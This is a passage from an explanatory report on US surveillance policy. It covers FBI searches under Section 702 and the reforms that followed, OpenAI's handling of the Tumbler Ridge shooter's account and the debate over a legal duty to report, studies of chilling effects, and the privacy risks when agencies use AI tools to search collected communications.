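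In 2014 PCLOB applied a stricter test to the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It looked for cases in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States, and found none. Nobody has published an equivalent case-by-case comparison for Section 702. The lapse of Section 702 in June 2026 hasn't provided one, because collection continued under the FISA Court's earlier approval. If the current certifications expire in March 2027 without a replacement, agencies could record which reports they can no longer produce.

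#### The value of searching for Americans

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2023 that the country was safer with Section 702, which lets the government collect foreigners' messages, than without it. But the board's three-member majority found that the FBI had offered little evidence of the value of most of the nearly five million searches for Americans it ran on those messages from 2019 to 2022. The board did see clear value in searches that helped identify victims of foreign hackers. The majority recommended that the FISA Court approve searches for Americans individually, and the two Republican members disagreed.

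The 2026 report gives one strong example involving a suspect. In 2023 the FBI disrupted a possible attack by an American who had picked out infrastructure sites in the United States, less than a month after agents first identified and searched for him. The report doesn't explain whether the agents already had enough evidence for a warrant or whether an emergency exception would have applied, so it is unclear whether a warrant rule would have stopped the search.

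President Trump removed PCLOB's three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member on a board that needs three for a quorum. Staff therefore produced the 2026 report without a vote by a quorum of the board. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) noted that the report's concern about the FBI searching too little was unusual for a watchdog that had historically focused on misuse. The concern has some support from Justice Department officials, who told PCLOB that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline may deter agents from justified searches. They also had anecdotal evidence that some agents read through the data by hand instead, which could expose more innocent people's messages than a search would.

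### Crimes solved with companies' data

Police can point to individual cases in which a company's data started an investigation or gave it a direction. Google's location records led detectives to Okello Chatrie when they had no suspect, and OpenAI's report about Darren Zhou alerted police in Florida to a threat that nobody had complained about. Such cases are better evidence of benefit than those in which the data only confirmed what police knew.

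The cases don't show how often demands succeed, and the companies' counts don't record whether a disclosure led to an arrest or cleared somebody. Researchers could test the effect of geofence warrants by comparing how many robberies police solved before and after Google moved location logs onto users' phones, in places that had relied heavily on the warrants and places that hadn't. Court rulings from the same years would complicate the comparison.

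### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

The killings in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, have become the main argument for making AI companies tell police about dangerous users. OpenAI's automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers examined the account, and the company banned it but did not contact police. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" at the time. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. According to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack.

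Victims' families began suing in April. Michigan Public (2026) describes a complaint filed on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the attacker gravely injured. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, and that the company failed to act when Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI says it learned of that account only after the shooting.

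New complaints in September allege that OpenAI's investigators had concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the RCMP. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators.

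No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, the failure lay more in who got to apply OpenAI's threshold than in the threshold itself. If OpenAI's account is right, the threshold excluded a user who went on to kill. The chat logs that Judge Corley ordered released on 3 December may help readers judge how specific the threats were, but they won't show how OpenAI's staff discussed the threats.

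#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI revised its safety procedures after its executives met Canadian ministers, who called the meeting disappointing. According to *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*, one of the executives, O'Leary, said the company would refer the banned account to police if it discovered it today. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals from July to September 2026, which is consistent with a lower threshold for referral, but without earlier figures it is unclear how far the threshold moved.

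#### Arguments over a legal duty

American law permits companies to disclose chats in an emergency but doesn't generally require them to. Supporters of requiring disclosure can cite *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. Many states adopted some version of that rule. But a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a company's reviewer usually has only text that might be a plan, a short story or an angry fantasy.

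OpenAI has argued that referring users to police too often could distress young people when officers arrive unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by Edelson, a law firm that has sued the company. The firm also quotes OpenAI's referral threshold at the time, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

Even good reviewers could send police many mistaken reports. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and 20 of their owners would go on to attack someone. If reviewers recognised 18 of those 20 and wrongly referred only 1% of the others, police would receive 18 real threats and about 1,000 false ones. Police might still want all the reports, but some of the wrongly reported users would face a frightening visit, and officers would have less time for each real threat. A company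 facing lawsuits for every missed attack would have reason to refer still more users.

A duty to search could also create a constitutional problem in the United States. When a company searches its own service for its own reasons, courts generally don't treat that as a government search. If Congress required the search, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the state and needed a warrant. The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the material they find but not to search for it.

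Lawmakers could impose a similar, narrower duty by requiring a report only when a company's own reviewers conclude that a threat is credible. On the September plaintiffs' account, that rule would have obliged OpenAI to call the RCMP. The rule might also encourage companies to review less or to avoid recording such conclusions. It is unclear whether a call in June would have prevented an attack eight months later, since that would have depended on what police found and what Canadian law let them do about it.

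### Improper searches by the FBI

Critics of Section 702 focus on what agencies do with Americans' messages after collecting them. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the Brennan Center's national-security programme, objects that Section 702 gives agents access to Americans' calls, texts and emails without a warrant, and told the Senate Judiciary Committee that there would be little to debate if the government used it only against hostile foreigners (Goitein, 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*).

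The FISA Court lets agents search for Americans without a warrant, but it considers these searches a further intrusion on privacy. In its *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the most recent annual renewal opinion the government has released, the court explained that a search for an American usually reflects an interest in someone the agency could not have targeted.

FBI agents searching Section 702 data must have a foreign-intelligence purpose and specific facts suggesting that the search will find such intelligence, and they must tailor the search to find it. Narrow exceptions cover situations such as threats to life. The FBI has broken these rules many times. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for protesters across the political spectrum, members of Congress, journalists and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The analyst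 who searched for the donors believed that foreigners were trying to influence the campaign, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the identifiers used had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search.

These findings are stronger evidence than outside allegations because they come largely from government reviewers and from opinions the court wrote after reading classified records. They establish that improper searches took place, but not how often those searches led agents to question, investigate or prosecute someone.

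#### The reforms and their results

The FBI changed its systems so that agents no longer search Section 702 data by default. Congress made that and other changes permanent in 2024, and required the Justice Department to audit every search for an American within 180 days. The FBI now considers compliance when deciding bonuses and promotions for field office heads.

PCLOB's staff reported that 98.66% of the audited searches in the first year complied with the rules. The Justice Department's inspector general found in October 2025 that the FBI no longer appeared to be breaking the rules on the scale of a few years earlier, though Goitein notes that the inspector general also cautioned against concluding that the problem was over. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) argues that the record should reassure members of Congress who doubted that the current administration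 would carry out the reforms in good faith.

The audits missed one kind of search. Since 2014, an FBI system had included a filter that let agents, after running a search, pick one participant from a list and read that person's messages. The FBI didn't treat this as a new search, so it kept no record, and agents gave no reason and got no approval. Justice Department reviewers noticed the problem in August 2024 and concluded in February 2025 that each use of the filter was a search. The FBI switched the filter off, then restored it with the required prompts and records.

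PCLOB's staff consider the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always displayed messages the first search had already found. The Justice Department thought most uses, though not necessarily all, would have met the standard for a search. But the rules exist to control when an agent singles out an American. An agent could run a proper search about a foreign target, see an American's name in the list and open only that person's messages. The approval requirement was meant to catch this. The Brennan Center is therefore right that nobody can know the true number of searches in 2024, though the sharp fall in the official count is probably real.

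A more recent opinion could change this assessment. According to press reports summarised by the Brennan Center, the court's secret opinion of 17 March 2026 found that the FBI had used another filter without following the rules, and that the NSA and CIA had used similar tools. Ron Wyden (2026) wrote to fellow senators that the opinion revealed "serious abuses". He has access to classified material as a member of the Intelligence Committee, but he is also a long-standing advocate of reform. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the deadline passed in September.

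Two other counts rose in 2025. The FBI's searches involving politicians, journalists, religious figures and other sensitive subjects increased from 227 to 839. Its searches for Americans solely to find evidence of a crime rose from 114 to 1,081, though the 2025 total may count some searches more than once. The law allows this second kind of search only to address threats to life or meet legal obligations such as sharing evidence with defendants, and the Justice Department reports no improper ones since the reforms. A few large criminal cases could account for the increase, but PCLOB doesn't explain it.

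### Studies of chilled behaviour

Surveillance can harm people whose data no agent ever reads, if fear of it stops them looking things up or speaking freely. The best-known studies of this effect use Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures, which suddenly made the public aware of surveillance that had been going on for years.

Legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as car bombs and al-Qaeda, from January 2012 to August 2014. In *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), he reported that views fell by roughly 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, after the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. Views had been rising before the disclosures and tended to decline afterwards. Groups of articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same pattern.

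In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first circulated in 2014, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten other countries, after asking people to rate how much trouble each term might cause. American searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by about two points on Google's 0-to-100 index. Internationally, searches for personally sensitive terms fell too.

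Both studies measured what people did, which makes them more convincing than surveys about how people would react to surveillance. But neither could follow individuals. Interest in terrorism also depends on the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing had drawn attention to it two months before Snowden's disclosures. Someone who stopped using Google for a sensitive subject may have switched to a more private search engine, which would appear in the data as a drop in searches even though the person still got the information. The comparison groups reduce these problems but don't remove them.

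In a 2016 experiment with 255 people, Elizabeth Stoycheff showed some participants a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity, then asked whether they would comment on a fictional Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made participants less likely to speak out if they felt that most people disagreed with them, particularly if they thought surveillance was justified. Random assignment makes it easier to attribute the difference to the reminder, but the sample was small and the post was invented.

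#### What people tell chatbots

Recent research on chatbots mostly measures how much people disclose, not what they hold back. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in spring 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*. About a third of those who had used AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or characters) had discussed something serious with one instead of a person, and about a quarter had shared personal information. Confiding in a chatbot doesn't show that they were unafraid of government access, because they may never have considered it.

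The effect could be larger for chatbots than for Google searches, because people often describe a symptom or legal problem in much more detail in a chat. It could be smaller if users find a chatbot's help hard to replace. Researchers could test this by comparing sensitive conversations before and after heavily publicised events, such as the first ChatGPT warrant in October 2025 or OpenAI's announcement that it would keep deleted chats. Only the companies have the records, and analysing them would mean examining private conversations, though a company could publish totals by subject.

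Outsiders could more easily run an experiment that randomly assigns some volunteers to read a short notice about police access before asking a chatbot for advice, then compares what each group disclosed. This would measure the effect of a warning, but it would not show how users behave when they have half forgotten about surveillance.

### AI tools that search collected data

Agencies collect far more than analysts can read. Goitein estimates that Section 702 now brings in close to a billion communications a year, scaling up a 2011 figure of 250 million in proportion to the growth in targets. The estimate is rough because it assumes each target still produces about as much data, but even a much lower figure would be far too much to read.

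A traditional search finds messages that contain particular words. A language model can turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search can find messages about the same subject even if they share no words with the query. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a 2026 *Texas Law Review* note, argues that tools recently approved for the NSA and CIA probably work this way. This is an inference, because the court documents are heavily redacted.

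The benefit could be substantial. A model could connect slang in one language with a code word in another, or identify the Ohio hospital that hackers were discussing without naming, so the FBI could warn it. It could also reduce how many irrelevant messages analysts open.

The same ability weakens the rules on searching for Americans. Under the agencies' procedures, those rules apply when an analyst searches with a term likely to identify a specific American, such as a name or email address. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* gives the example of an analyst asking a model who is organising a protest. The model could name someone even though the analyst typed no identifier. If the NSA had collected the Lyon engineer's messages, an analyst could ask which American firms were buying satellite parts, and the model might name the customer in Ohio.

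The article raises a similar concern about masking, the practice of replacing an American's name in intelligence reports with a label such as "USP1". A model that reads many reports together might work out who USP1 is without the formal request that analysts must normally make and the agency must record. Models could also generate reasons to keep messages past the usual five-year limit, and do so faster than officials could properly check those reasons.

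The FBI's filter suggests a partial remedy. After the Justice Department decided that picking a name from a list counted as a search, engineers made the system record each selection and require a reason. Similarly, when a model identifies an American, agencies could hide the person's identity until an analyst justifies seeing it. That would work less well if the model had already used the hidden information to decide what to show next. The *Texas Law Review* note would make "human observability" the threshold test for automated steps. A rule that applied only once a person saw the results would let agencies use machines to analyse everybody's messages first.

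A model may also misclassify a joke as a threat. If the person never attacks anyone, the agency can't easily tell whether the warning was wrong or its own response prevented an attack. Tools that return the original messages are safer than those that return only a summary, because analysts can check the source. Even then, analysts may trust a confidently worded answer too readily.

Combining collected messages with purchased data would increase both the benefit and the harm. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as warning that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a comprehensive picture of a person's life. The article was written by people who served in government and consider Section 702 indispensable. It also examines OpenAI's March 2026 contract with the Defense Department, which prohibits intentional domestic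 surveillance of Americans, and urges Congress to ask what the word "intentionally" would still permit. Section 702 is a good test of that wording because the government describes its collection of Americans' messages under the program as incidental.
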